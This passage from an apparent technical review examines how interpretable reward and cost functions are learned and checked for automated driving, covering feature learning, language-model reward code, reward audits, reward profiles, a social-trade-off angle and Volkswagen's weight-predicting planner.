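Katz and colleagues asked 15 licensed drivers 100 questions each about a three-lane road on which the other car always made the same lane change. Each question was a choice between two trajectories, which software selected based on the driver's previous answers. An earlier selection method had produced very unrealistic questions, such as a choice between hitting the other car repeatedly and driving backwards off the road, so the researchers showed only trajectories that were optimal under some plausible set of weights. For each driver, they trained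 40 networks on 70 of the answers, picked the best five using the other 30, and tested those five on 75 new questions.

Adding the learned feature improved prediction accuracy for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2 to 21 per cent. If the feature were equally likely to help or harm each driver, 14 or more improvements would happen by chance only about once in 2,000 studies. The exception was the driver whose answers the hand-coded features already predicted best. With the hand-coded features alone, the best trajectories for nearly all the drivers were almost identical, but adding the learned feature made them visibly different. The gains were measured on new questions about the same scene, so they do not show that a driver's feature would predict choices in a different scene, such as a junction.

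To interpret the network, Katz and colleagues varied one or two inputs while keeping the others fixed. For one driver, the feature was highest when the car pointed straight ahead and was just to the left of the other car. It fell close to the other car and outside the lanes. The feature had the same value in front of the other car as behind it because the network received only the distance between the cars. When they added an input for whether the gap was growing or shrinking, a preference for being in front appeared. The learned feature was therefore still limited by the inputs its designers supplied.

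The network also makes the hand-coded weights harder to interpret. For some drivers, the learned feature favoured turning right, and a high weight on the hand-coded heading feature cancelled this out. Someone who looked only at the weights might conclude that these drivers cared unusually strongly about driving straight.

### Teaching one feature at a time

A system that learns from demonstrations has to infer which features matter and, at the same time, how a person trades them off. *Inducing structure in reward learning by learning features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) separates these tasks with a method called Feature Expansive Reward Learning. To teach a robot arm to keep a cup of coffee away from a laptop, a person first moves the arm from a position above the laptop to one at a comfortable distance. The feature's value should fall steadily along this movement, which is called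 a feature trace.

A neural network learns the feature by predicting which of two positions on a trace has the higher value, so the person never has to give a number. The average trace in the experiments contained 31 positions, which provides 465 pairs to compare. Training also pushes the starting points of all traces towards the same high value and the end points towards the same low value, although people can specify intermediate values if necessary.

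The method can also detect that a feature is missing. When someone pushes the arm, the software calculates the most efficient push that would have changed the known features in the same way. If the actual push is very different, the person was probably trying to change something that no feature measures, so the software prompts them for traces of a new feature. A car could do the same when a passenger steers much further than its features would explain.

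Bobu and colleagues compared the method with deep IRL, which learns a reward network from demonstrations. In one experiment, the arm started with two features and had to learn a third, either distance to a laptop, to the table or to a person. Each method received up to ten traces or demonstrations, and each demonstration was about twice as long as a trace. The rewards learned from traces were closer to the true reward across 10,000 positions, many of them far from the training data. They also produced better movements for 100 new pairs of starting points and goals.

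The result is good evidence for transfer to new positions, but it does not isolate the effect of separate features. Traces also give the learner information that demonstrations lack, because traces cover bad positions that a good demonstration avoids.

When the arm had to learn the whole reward from scratch, feature traces and deep IRL performed similarly with one simple feature, and feature traces did better with two or three. The advantage also depended on how well people taught the features. Twelve novices taught features by moving a simulated arm with a mouse. One novice-taught feature outperformed deep IRL when the arm already knew the others, but a reward that combined several such features did not reliably improve on deep IRL. In these comparisons, deep IRL used expert demonstrations from the real arm, which favoured it.

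Driving would bring further difficulties. Bobu and colleagues expect people to find it harder to give good traces for slowing down near objects than for distance, and people may not know how to demonstrate an abstract feature such as comfort.

### Explaining a correction in words

*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses language to work out why a person has corrected a car. A driver who steers away from a traffic cone also moves away from the lane centre, so a method that learns from the steering alone may change the weights on both cone distance and lane position. If the driver adds "Stay away from the cones!", it is much clearer that the correction was about the cones.

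One language model marks the features that the remark refers to. Another suggests how far each weight should move and how confident it is in that suggestion. The update for each weight is

new weight = old weight + (σ²ΔΦ + μ) / (σ²/p + 1)

where ΔΦ is the change in the feature caused by the steering, μ is the suggested shift and σ² is the uncertainty of the suggestion. The quantity p determines how freely the weight can move, and it is much smaller for features that the first language model did not mark.

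For example, suppose the driver's steering changes the cone and lane features by 0.5 each. With p = 1, an update from the steering alone would move both weights by 0.5. If the language model suggests a shift of 1 for the cone weight with σ² = 1, that weight moves by (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. With p = 0.01, σ² = 1 and no suggested shift, the lane weight moves by 0.5/101, or about 0.005.

The simulated tests used four scenes:

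- A two-lane road with a cone
- The same road with a cone and a puddle
- A three-lane road with a cone, a puddle and another car
- A four-lane road with several of each

Designers had defined up to six features in advance, so language was used to select among them rather than to create new ones. The error was the squared difference between the normalised learned and true weights. In the scene with a cone and a puddle, it was 0.594 for steering corrections alone, 0.303 when language was used only to mark the relevant features, and 0.076 for the full method.

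In the most complex scene, including the steering in the formula did not improve accuracy. The full method had an error of 0.206, while a version that only described the steering correction to the language models had 0.202. The researchers also tested the method with real users, fifteen non-experts who used a steering wheel and taught the car behaviour they had been shown. In this test, the full method had significantly lower error than either the language-only version (p = 0.015) or steering alone (p = 0.040). Abi Nader and colleagues explain that people often gave instructions such as "move to the right lane", which do not correspond directly to any feature.

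The errors are for weights learned within each scene, so they do not measure how well weights from the cone scene would work in the four-lane scene. The simulated driver's true reward also used the same features as the learner, so the learner could not be missing a feature.

### Language models that write rewards

Sapora and colleagues have a language model write the reward as code, based on demonstrations instead of a task description. The model is first given expert and random trajectories and writes several Python functions intended to give expert states high scores. A search program measures how well each function separates expert states from the others, returns the mistakes to the language model, and keeps the best revisions. A policy trained on the best function then produces new trajectories, which serve as further negative examples.

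On four simulated robots, this process needed about 2,000 calls to the language model per task. With the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B, the resulting policies scored 2,229 on Walker and 5,921 on Humanoid, compared with 2,108 and 6,521 for the best neural-network baselines with 200 demonstrations. Sapora and colleagues also tested the method on simulated mazes and on controlling Android apps, but not on driving.

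Some researchers call reward code inherently interpretable because people can inspect and run it. *Weights or Skills?* (2026) reports that Eureka, an earlier system that writes reward code from a task description, produced rewards that outperformed those of human experts on 83 per cent of 29 simulated tasks. *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (2026) also credits Eureka with useful rewards but criticises their lack of interpretability and compositional structure. Both views of interpretability can be right, because a person can follow each line of a program and still struggle to predict the combined effect of its conditions and thresholds.

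Driving researchers have used language models in reward design. In Revolve, a comparison method in *DriveMind* (2025), a language model searches for driving reward code. *AED* (2025) extends reward design based on human preferences to traffic, as part of a search for weaknesses in driving policies. Its rewards have to account for who is responsible when several road users interact.

*Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a language model control over a planner's cost function. The planner samples many sequences of control commands and scores them on criteria that include the probability of a collision. The language model adjusts the weights in the cost function whenever the car enters a new scenario or the user makes a request. A single set of weights therefore doesn't have to work in every scenario, but to predict the car's behaviour, a person would also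 have to predict how the language model will change the weights.

*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) computes part of its reward by comparing camera images with written descriptions. A person can read the descriptions, but the comparison relies on latent features in a neural network.

### Who supplies the vocabulary

The methods differ in where their features come from and in what people must provide.

| Method | Source of the features | Data for learning | Test conditions |
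|---|---|---|---|
| Baimukashev and colleagues, both methods | Polynomials of given state variables | 100 to 200 demonstrations per task | New starting conditions in the same simulated tasks |
| Katz and colleagues | Four hand-coded features and one learned for each driver | 100 choices per driver | New choices in the same driving scene |
| Bobu and colleagues | Features that people teach | About ten traces per feature, plus corrections or demonstrations | New positions, starting points and goals for a robot arm |
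| Abi Nader and colleagues | Up to six predefined driving features | Up to four corrections with remarks in each simulated run | Four driving scenes, with learning in each |
| Sapora and colleagues | Code from a language model | Expert and random trajectories | Simulated robots, mazes and phone apps |

Designers still choose the raw measurements in most of these methods, so neither a polynomial nor a neural network can account for a wet road if nothing measures it. A language model might suggest adding a sensor, but reward code can only use the data that the car provides.

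The two driving studies with detailed results, by Katz and colleagues and by Abi Nader and colleagues, do not report learning weights in one scenario and using them in another. Baimukashev and colleagues suggest that different experts might share a set of features but weight them differently, and the same could be true of different kinds of driving. To test whether features transfer separately from weights, a researcher could select features from motorway recordings and apply them at a roundabout twice, once with the motorway weights and once with weights refitted there. If only the refitted version predicted human driving well, the features would have transferred but the weights would not. If both versions did badly, the features selected from the motorway recordings would probably be missing one that matters at roundabouts.

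## What people can learn by reading a cost function

Designers who use named features, instead of letting a neural network learn its own, expect other people to be able to check the resulting cost function. Those people might look for mistakes in the function, explain a decision a driver has already made, or predict what a car will do next. A function can be readable enough for one of these tasks but little help with the others.

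### Checking a reward by adding it up

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposed eight checks for rewards and applied them to the rewards in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. Researchers had designed these rewards by hand, mostly from terms anyone can understand, such as speed, progress and collisions.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Example |
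|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward includes hints about how to drive, and nobody has shown that they are harmless | A penalty for changing lanes discourages moving away from an erratic driver |
| Preference order | The reward ranks two trips differently from nearly everyone | A crash scores higher than staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | Driving scores higher than staying parked even when crashes are frequent | Driving pays off at one crash per kilometre |
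| Loopholes | A trained policy earns more by behaving badly | A car circles to collect the same progress points again |
| Missing features | No term measures an outcome that matters | Nothing measures passenger comfort |
| Redundant features | Two terms count the same harm | A crash penalty and a repair bill both cover damage to the car |
| Trial and error | Designers adjusted the reward until one algorithm drove well | The reward may fail with another algorithm |
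| Incomplete description | A paper leaves out part of the problem | Readers don't know when a trip ends |

Failing any of the first four checks reveals a flaw in the reward. Failing one of the others is only a warning.

The paper that introduced the driving simulator CARLA provides a simple calculation for the preference check. Its reward is

R = d + 0.05v − 0.00002c − 2s − 2o

where d is the distance gained along the route in metres, v the change in speed in km/h and c the change in collision damage, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two terms are the changes in how much of the car overlaps the pavement (s) and the opposite lane (o). Knox and colleagues added up the reward for three versions of a one-kilometre trip:

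| Trip | Progress | Speed | Damage | Opposite lane | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays parked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drives at 60 km/h and crashes halfway | 500 | 3 | −0.00002 | −2 | 501 |
| Arrives safely at 60 km/h | 1,000 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1,003 |

A guaranteed crash therefore scores 501 points more than leaving the car parked. A perfect driver would still avoid crashing, because arriving safely scores highest. The flaw matters when safe arrival is uncertain and the car has to decide whether to set off.

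Increasing the damage weight to 1,000 would correct the order of the three trips, but not the risk tolerance. The car earns about 1,000 points per kilometre, so driving would still score higher than staying parked even if the car crashed almost once per kilometre. To rule out driving with more than one crash per 100,000 kilometres, the weight would have to be about 100 million, which few people would guess from the formula.

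Of the nine rewards that allowed this calculation, seven scored the crash above staying parked, although one of the seven was for a racing game. The other two scored driving and staying parked equally at about 1 and 0.1 kilometres per crash. Even the stricter of these would score driving higher at a crash rate 4,666 times the researchers' estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. These figures depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, but more careful assumptions would hardly eliminate such a large difference.

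An agent that is just beginning to learn might learn never to move if the crash penalty is huge. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting training with a small penalty and gradually raising it to its true value. The final reward then has an acceptable risk tolerance, and the temporary rewards are used only to help the agent learn.

All these rewards had features with plain meanings but were still flawed. One likely reason is that designers watched how the cars drove rather than calculating total rewards. All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the policy drove satisfactorily. Outsiders would also have struggled to calculate the totals, since only one of the ten papers examined in detail fully specified its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a trip.

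The audit supports the first sense of transparency, meaningful features, because adding up the points for a crash requires knowing what each term measures. It also shows how to compare weights by working out what they imply for whole trips. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Money could serve as a common unit for discomfort and crash risk, though someone would still have to put a price on a jerky ride.

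The same checks could partly evaluate learned cost functions. With Wu and colleagues' merging weights, for example, matching the dataset's closest encounter on both closeness features adds only 0.029 to a trajectory's cost. Accelerating or braking at 17 per cent of the dataset's maximum adds the same amount, so a planner using these weights would need a separate safeguard against close encounters.

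### Explaining a decision with a reward profile

An investigator may want to know why a particular driver braked. *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles* (Howard, Hawes and Kunze, 2025) fits a separate set of six weights, called a reward profile, to each decision. Five of the weights apply to lane changes, the gap to the car in front, high speed, low speed and whether the car avoids a strong outside force, such as that of a collision. The sixth multiplies a constant.

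The method simulates other actions the driver could have taken, each with a target speed and lane. It scores each simulated outcome close to 1 if it resembles what happened and close to 0 if it is very different. Linear regression then finds the weights that best reproduce these scores from the features.

To find out whether another car influenced the decision, the method simulates what would have happened if that car had carried on as before. It uses the fitted profile to plan the driver's best action in both the original and simulated cases. If the two actions differ enough, the method records a causal link and takes the driver's motive from the profile. For example, the explanation might be that the green car slowed down because the red car overtook it, and that the green car's driver prioritizes safety.

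Howard and colleagues chose linear weights because people can interpret them easily, but their speed features show how quickly this gets difficult. For a final speed of v metres per second, the features are

high speed: e^(0.05(v − 31.3))
low speed: e^(−0.05v)

A reader has to combine the weights on the two speed features to learn what speed the driver prefers. If both weights are negative and equal, the preferred speed is 15.65 metres per second. Doubling the weight on the low-speed feature then raises it to about 22.6 metres per second. If both weights are positive and equal, 15.65 becomes the worst speed.

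The collision feature is even easier to misread. Its formula gives 1 when the outside force stays below 1,000 newtons, but the paper's text says it gives 1 when the force exceeds that limit. Anyone relying on the text would conclude that a driver with a positive weight on this feature likes collisions.

It may also be impossible to identify some of the six weights from a single decision. For example, if none of the simulated alternatives involves a collision, the collision feature always equals 1, so the regression cannot separate its effect from the constant.

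Howard and colleagues tested the method on 115 scenes from highD, a set of German motorway recordings. Each scene had two cars close together in one lane and several other vehicles. The researchers assumed that the two close cars influenced each other and that there were no other links between vehicles. The method found 83.5 per cent of the assumed links and had an F1 score of 0.768. F1 combines the share of true links found with the share of reported links that are true. The method was much more precise than their earlier reward-based method, though another version of that earlier work had a higher F1 score.

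This test measures whether the method links the right cars, but not whether it gives the right motive. The paper's evidence on motives is four example scenes from motorways, slip roads and intersections. In one plausible example, a car accelerates because the car ahead turns off, and its profile suggests a driver who wants both a particular speed and a larger gap. In another, the method detects an interaction that probably did take place, but only because it predicts that a car will leave the road in both simulated worlds. No feature measures whether a car follows its lane. The test would count this link as correct even though the method found it for a nonsensical reason.

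Reward profiles benefit from meaningful features, but there is little evidence that their weights reveal drivers' real motives. The profiles also explain an action only after it happens, using weights chosen to make that action score well. A harder test would be to fit a profile to one decision and use it to predict the same driver's next one. If the prediction failed, either the driver's priorities had changed or the first explanation was wrong.

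### From the reward to the policy's attention

Even a clear reward does not show what a neural network has learned from it. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem by comparing driving policies trained with three different rewards, which were designed by hand, not learned from human driving.

Each policy's network assigns attention weights to 280 inputs, which describe the car itself, other road users, the road layout, traffic lights and the planned route. The weights add up to 1 and determine how strongly each input contributes to the network's next calculation. The researchers measured these weights on scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset that had not been used for training, so the runs tested transfer to new recordings. Each run was a closed-loop test of up to eight seconds.

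| Reward | Terms at each time step | Scenarios | Attention to route | Attention to road layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | −1 each for a collision, leaving the road or running a red light | 3 | 7.1% | 63.2% |
| Minimal | Basic, plus 0.2 for progress and −0.2 for leaving the route | 50 | 33.5% | 42.7% |
| Complete | Minimal, plus 0.2 for comfort, −0.1 for speeding and up to −0.2 for a time to collision below 1.5 seconds | 50 | 16.4% | 52.1% |

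The low attention to the route under the basic reward makes sense, because that reward doesn't depend on following the route. But the attention figure comes from only three scenarios, and the basic policy crashed in two of them.

In the comparison based on all 50 scenarios, attention to the route was half as high with the complete reward as with the minimal one, even though both have exactly the same navigation terms. The terms added in the complete reward apparently drew attention elsewhere. Benabdelouahad and colleagues describe attention to the route as following the reward's navigation content, but that content did not change here. A person who looked only at the weights on progress and route-following would have predicted no change in attention.

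With the complete reward, attention to other road users rose from 4.2 to 5.6 per cent. It also tended to increase with the risk of a collision. In the 31 scenarios where risk varied enough to measure this, the average correlation was 0.29 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.44). Pooling all the time steps gave a correlation of only 0.09, because scenarios differ in their usual levels of risk and attention.

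The researchers also report that the complete reward creates a habit of watching other road users even when there is no immediate danger. The policy trained with it did this more than the minimal policy in 16 of the 26 scenarios suitable for comparison. If each policy were equally likely to watch more in any scenario, a result of 16 or more would happen by chance about one time in six. The reported average increase of 151 per cent covers only those 16 scenarios, not the ten where the difference was absent or reversed.

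Benabdelouahad and colleagues attribute this vigilance to the penalty for a short time to collision, but the complete reward also adds terms for comfort and speeding. They compare one trained policy per reward, so some of the difference could be due to chance in training. To isolate the penalty's effect, they would need to add it alone and repeat the training several times.

The study provides little support for any of the three senses of transparency because it examines the network, not people's understanding of the reward. It does help designers look for surprises: if attention to other road users falls after they add a safety term, they have a reason to investigate. The researchers avoid claiming that attention explains a policy's decisions, and a policy could attend closely to a cyclist and still drive too close.

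### Social behaviour as a single number

A regulator would probably find one number easier to use than a table of weights. Koev (2026), in *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, expresses the trade-off between a car's own progress and its effect on others as an angle α:

R = cos(α) × own reward + sin(α) × social reward

At 0 degrees only the car's own reward counts, at 45 degrees both rewards count equally, and at 90 degrees only the social reward counts. The car's own reward covers progress, speed, arrival and collisions. The social reward adds points when the car slows down near approaching traffic and subtracts points when it forces other cars to brake.

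Koev combined this formula with IQ-Learn, a form of IRL that recovers a reward from demonstrations by estimating the long-term value of each action. His version adds a penalty on the squared difference between the recovered reward and a multiple of R. Equal numbers of demonstrations came from simulated experts trained at 0, 45 and 90 degrees. The car is meant to learn driving skills from all of them but social behaviour from the chosen angle.

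In a five-by-five grid with one other car, the learned policy went straight ahead at 0 degrees, waited one step at 45 and waited four steps at 90. In a seven-by-seven grid with more traffic, the car rushed across at 0 degrees, yielded selectively at 45 and never crossed at 90. In both grids, ordinary IQ-Learn gave the same result as the 90-degree setting.

The last environment was a simulated four-way intersection with continuous movement and reactive traffic. The table gives closed-loop results in the training environment, with the corresponding expert's result in brackets.

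| Target angle | Arrived | Collided | Ran out of time | Measured angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 55% (70%) | 29% (29%) | 16% (1%) | 0° |
| 45° | 46% (54%) | 23% (25%) | 32% (21%) | 30° |
| 90° | 1% (0%) | 11% (29%) | 88% (71%) | 131° |

Ordinary IQ-Learn arrived in 23.6 per cent of trips and collided in 18 per cent. Choosing 0 or 45 degrees roughly doubled the arrival rate but also increased collisions, and none of these policies is close to safe enough for a real road. The arrival rate was 15 percentage points below the experts' at 0 degrees and 8 points below at 45 degrees. The 2-point lower collision rate at 45 degrees is within the variation between runs, although the thesis treats it as evidence that the car combined skills from all the demonstrations.

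The angle clearly changed the car's behaviour in the expected direction, but it was much less useful for predicting the size of the change. Increasing the angle from 0 to 45 degrees lowered the arrival rate by 9 percentage points, while increasing it from 45 to 90 lowered the rate by another 45 points and left the car almost always stationary.

The social reward helps explain why. Koev intended it to require active interaction, but a car can collect points by standing still near the junction. In the seven-by-seven grid, it earns 0.2 points per approaching car at each step. If another car were approaching throughout a 25-step episode, waiting would earn 5 points, and crossing would stop the points. At 90 degrees the car earns nothing for its own arrival, so it has no reason to cross. Adding up the points for waiting and for crossing, as in Knox's preference check, could have revealed this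 before training.

The thesis also proposes an audit in which a regulator calculates an angle from the car's own reward and its social reward, then compares it with the target angle. In the seven-by-seven grid, targets of 0, 45 and 90 degrees produced measured angles of −42, 39 and 152. A negative angle means the car's social reward was negative, and an angle above 90 means its own reward was negative.

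But the target angle sets only how much each kind of point is worth, while the measured angle also depends on how many points of each kind the traffic allows the car to earn. The experts trained at 0, 45 and 90 degrees have measured angles of about −16, 8 and 90, calculated from their average rewards at the intersection. The 45-degree expert would therefore look almost selfish in an audit, even though it was trained on exactly the intended reward. A regulator would need to compare a car with a reference policy in the same traffic, not just with the target angle.

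Koev's results support the idea that people can compare the weights in a cost function, because the angle makes one important trade-off explicit. They partly support the idea that people can predict the car's behavior, since a higher angle reliably produced a more cautious car in each environment. There is no evidence yet that an angle means the same thing in different scenarios. Koev trained a new policy for each environment and had to define by hand where the car could affect others, so even the social feature would need changes at a different kind of junction. That feature also ignores pedestrians and cyclists.

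### Testing people's predictions

None of these four works asked people to read a cost function and predict what a car would do. Knox and colleagues did the calculations themselves, Howard and colleagues scored links between cars, and the other two measured trained policies. The four works' results therefore cannot show whether a passenger, a safety engineer or a regulator would understand a car better after seeing its features and weights.

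Researchers could test what people learn from a cost function by showing them a driving scene with several candidate trajectories and asking which one the car will take. One group would see only the scene, another would also see the feature names, and a third would see both the names and the weights. The first group is a necessary baseline because most people can already guess that a car will stop for a lorry. If all three groups did equally well, the weights would not have helped people predict what the car will do.

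The scenes should include cases where sensible drivers might disagree, such as whether to brake for a merging car or change lanes, and a manoeuvre that participants have not seen the car perform. Participants who understood the car's trade-offs might still predict its choice at a roundabout after seeing it only on a motorway, where memorising its habits would have given them little to go on. The researchers would also need to record whether the car drove sensibly in the new scenes, because people could correctly predict a bad decision.

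## One set of weights or several: Volkswagen's planner and models of individual drivers

A table of weights is most useful to a reader if the car applies the same weights everywhere. Researchers at Volkswagen started with one linear cost function for each kind of road and, within a year, moved to a neural network that sets new weights several times a second. Other groups keep the weights constant over time but learn a separate set for each driver or driving style.

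### Learning from the planner's own candidates

Many planners choose a manoeuvre from a list, such as a lane change, and then calculate a trajectory for it. This causes difficulty when a situation fits nothing on the list. *Driving with Style* (Rosbach, James and colleagues, 2019) uses a planner without such a list. From the car's current state, the planner tries many combinations of acceleration and wheel angle, calculates where each one leads, and repeats this from each new state until the end of the planning period. Even ten combinations at each of six steps would give a million trajectories. After each step, the planner therefore discards redundant states with high costs, while keeping enough variety for the final set to include lane changes, swerves and emergency stops. About 4,000 candidate trajectories remain, and the car follows the lowest-cost one that also meets separate constraints.

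These candidates make maximum-entropy IRL practical. Where Huang and colleagues compare the human's trajectory with about 30 candidates, Rosbach and colleagues use the thousands that their planner generates anyway:

1. Replay a recording of a human drive and run the planner at each moment with some starting weights.
2. Store the features of all the candidates.
3. Find the stored candidates closest to the human's trajectory in position and heading, and treat them as the demonstrations. Skip any moment where no candidate is close enough.
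4. Adjust the weights by the usual matching of average features.

The planner doesn't have to run again while the weights change, which saves a lot of computing time. The third step also avoids a problem with the roundabout recordings of Wu and colleagues, where tracking errors may have made human driving look jerkier than the smooth candidates. Here the demonstration is one of the candidates, so it is as smooth as the alternatives.

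However, the planner uses the starting weights to decide which states to discard, so those weights affect which candidates the learning algorithm receives. When the researchers started with an expert's weights instead of random ones, the demonstrations were on average 7 per cent closer to the human drive. The researchers suggest refreshing the stored candidates as the weights improve.

### Learned weights against an expert's

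The cost function has 12 features. Seven describe the car's motion, including acceleration, jerk, the difference from a target speed, and "creeping", which discourages very slow movement where a full stop would be better. The other five relate to the road, including the distance to the lane centre and kerbs, and areas such as zebra crossings where the car may have to stop.

Rosbach and colleagues recorded human driving in a prototype vehicle on straight and curvy roads. They switched off the recognition of other road users, so the results apply only to static surroundings. They learned separate weights for each type of road, then measured the distance between the planner's chosen trajectory and the human driver's on test stretches. The table shows how much learning reduced the average distance.

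| Road | Starting weights | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | Random | 73% |
| Straight | Expert | 22% |
| Curvy | Random | 43% |
| Curvy | Expert | 4% |

They conclude that learning the weights works better than tuning them by hand. The large reductions from random weights are weak evidence for this, because random weights are a poor starting point. The smaller reductions compare learned weights with the expert's, but the expert had tuned one function for driving in general, while each learned function only had to handle one type of road. Some of the 22 per cent reduction may therefore come from specialisation. The expert may also have aimed for comfortable driving, while the score measures similarity to a human drive.

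The test covers transfer to other stretches of the same type of road. The paper gives no figures for using the straight-road weights on curves or the other way round. The test was also not closed-loop, because the software moved the car back to the human's position after every planning cycle (one round of generating and scoring candidates).

### A network that sets the weights

The same group argues in *Driving Style Encoder* that one linear reward does not generalise well because drivers' priorities change with the situation. For example, drivers care about staying near the lane centre on a straight road but allow themselves more deviation in a bend.

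Changing priorities of this kind can be a sign of a missing feature. Suppose the weight on deviation from the lane centre, d, should be 3 on a straight road and 1 in a sharp bend. If b is 0 on the straight and 1 in the bend, the cost of deviation is

(3 − 2b)d = 3d − 2bd

A linear cost with constant weights can represent this exactly if bd is a feature. But designers would first have to realise that bends affect how much deviation matters, and there may be many such combinations. The Volkswagen group instead trained a neural network to find them.

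In each planning cycle, the network receives 15 features and 8 control values for every candidate trajectory and predicts 15 weights for the next cycle. The planner averages recent predictions so that the weights change smoothly. Training uses the usual difference between expected and observed features, but to adjust the network's parameters instead of adjusting the 15 weights directly.

The demonstrations came from three drives through central Hamburg, again without moving road users. They totaled only 15 minutes of driving, according to Rosbach's doctoral thesis, *A Hybrid Approach to Automated Driving* (2024). They still gave about 5,000 planning cycles with some 5,000 candidates each.

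*Driving Style Encoder* compares the network with two simpler ways of using several sets of weights. The first uses a separate linear function for each of four situations, and the software receives the car's current situation as an input. The second sorts the demonstrations into clusters automatically, alternating between estimating which cluster each demonstration belongs to and refitting each cluster's weights. No human trajectory is available while driving, so the clustering method infers the situation from the planner's last choice. The table shows how close the network's trajectories came to the human drive on test stretches, relative to the other two methods.

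| Situation | Against clusters | Against separate linear functions |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp curves | 21% closer | About equal |
| Stopping, starting and turning at lights | 21% closer | About equal |
| Stopping and starting at lights | About equal | 13% closer |
| Lane following | Further away | Further away |

The network therefore did about as well as separate linear functions, without anyone having to label the situations. All four situations were in the training data, and the test stretches were on the same city route, so these results do not show how the network would perform in a new situation.

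The paper's evidence against using one linear function everywhere comes from training results. The average distance between the candidates and the human drive, weighted by the candidates' probabilities, fell by 60 per cent with one linear function, 74 per cent with clusters and 78 per cent with the network. More flexible models normally fit their training data better, so these figures alone are weak support for the argument.

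In lane following, the simplest situation, the network's weights varied a lot and it drove worse than the simpler methods. The paper partly attributes the separate linear function's good results to overfitting to straight roads. But the function did better on stretches held back from training, so it seems to have specialised usefully. Some of the variation in the network's weights may be harmless, because lane-following recordings determine few of the 15 weights, but some of it probably affected the planner's choices, since the driving also suffered.

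A later network described by Rosbach learns how much to rely on each recent cycle instead of averaging them equally. It did best in a comparison on a multi-lane oval course with other vehicles, where it drove in closed loop without a separate collision check.

### Reading weights that keep changing

The network's output is as readable as any other table of weights, and Rosbach recommends tracing the weights over time to see how the predictions change. If the car brakes sharply, an investigator can look up the weights at that moment and might find that jerk had a very low weight. But the network produces five or six new tables every second, so a 15-minute recording with 5,000 cycles contains about 75,000 weights.

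The rule that produces the weights is much harder to interpret. The network receives 23 numbers for each of 5,000 candidates, or about 115,000 numbers per cycle. Rosbach acknowledges that this input is not intuitively understandable and suggests using overhead images of the road instead. Images would make it easier to see what information the network had, but not how it turned that information into weights.

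This also makes it harder to check the car before anyone drives it. Knox and colleagues could add up the reward for a whole trip because they knew the weights in advance. Here an engineer would have to run the network in every situation of interest, and similar situations might produce different weights. The network's last layer does not restrict the sign of its output, so the weight on jerk, for example, could turn negative and reward jerky driving. Engineers could limit each weight to a range and check the planner at the extremes. Rosbach suggests keeping expert-tuned weights as a backup for cases where the learned ones lead to inappropriate behaviour.

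Separate linear functions are easier to check, because an engineer has only four tables to read and a simple rule for choosing between them. Overall, their results in Hamburg were similar to the network's, so the main benefit of the network was that nobody had to define and recognise the situations. This could be valuable on a larger scale because, as Rosbach points out, situations blend into one another, and software may struggle to tell when one ends and the next begins.

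### Personal weights from one minute of driving

Drivers also differ from each other. Huang and colleagues repeated their comparison of personal and general weights on the NGSIM motorway recordings after removing the feature for making other drivers brake, and after changing how they simulated the surrounding traffic. The table shows average test error in metres.

| Model | Personal weights | General weights |
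|---|---|---|
| Full model | 2.07 | 2.68 |
| Without the interaction feature | 2.20 | 3.41 |
| Learned with traffic that never reacts | 2.15 | 3.17 |
| Full model, tested with forecast traffic | 2.32 | 2.72 |

Personal weights gave the lower error in every row, and the difference in the full model is statistically significant (p < 0.001). But the two columns involve different kinds of transfer. The personal weights were trained and tested on overlapping pieces of the same drive, while most of the drivers used to test the general weights were not in the training data. Because the road and traffic were almost the same in training and testing for the personal weights, some of the improvement may have little to do with the driver's personality.

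Consistent with this, removing the interaction feature raised the error by 27 per cent for the general weights but by only 6 per cent for the personal ones. If the same cars surround a driver throughout training and testing, the other weights can adjust to compensate for the missing feature. A general function has to work among many different groups of cars, so it depends more on the interaction feature.

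An algorithm can mistake a difference in situation for a difference between drivers. Suppose two drivers have identical preferences, each giving discomfort and delay a weight of 1. Each can take a bend briskly (discomfort 1, delay 0) or gently (discomfort 0, delay 1), so on an ordinary road they choose each trajectory half the time.

One driver's recordings, however, come from a road with a zebra crossing just after the bend, which adds 1.5 to the cost of arriving fast. This driver takes the bend briskly only 18 per cent of the time. Without a feature for the crossing, the algorithm can fit this behaviour only by making the weight on discomfort 1.5 higher than the weight on delay, so the driver will appear to value comfort. On a road with no crossing, the learned weights will predict gentle driving 82 per cent of the time, but the driver will choose it only half the time.

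Each NGSIM driver appears for only about a minute. A driver boxed in by lorries for that minute may seem to care little about speed, even if they drive fast on an empty road. Personal weights could still help a car predict what that driver will do in the next few seconds, because the lorries will probably still be there. The weights are less suitable for a car meant to copy its owner's style everywhere, one of the uses Huang and colleagues have in mind.

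The advantage of personal weights also shrinks, from 0.61 to 0.41 metres, when the planner has to forecast the surrounding traffic instead of using recordings. This is mainly because the error with personal weights rises. Huang and colleagues attribute this to less accurate estimates of the risk features, which have high weights for most drivers.

### A range of cost functions

When there is little data for each driver, a learning algorithm can look for others with similar driving styles. In *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020) learn a distribution of cost functions instead of a single one. They used 210 trajectories for training and 60 for testing, all from cars driving through a German or an American roundabout with little interference from others. The features were acceleration, jerk and the difference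 from a desired speed that depended on how sharply the road curved.

The researchers tried two methods. The first groups the training trajectories into three clusters with similar features and learns weights for each cluster. The second learns weights from each trajectory separately. For a new driver, this second method uses a short stretch of observed driving to find the training trajectories with the most similar features, then averages their weights, with the closest matches counting most. Both methods predict the rest of the driver's trajectory by planning with the chosen weights.

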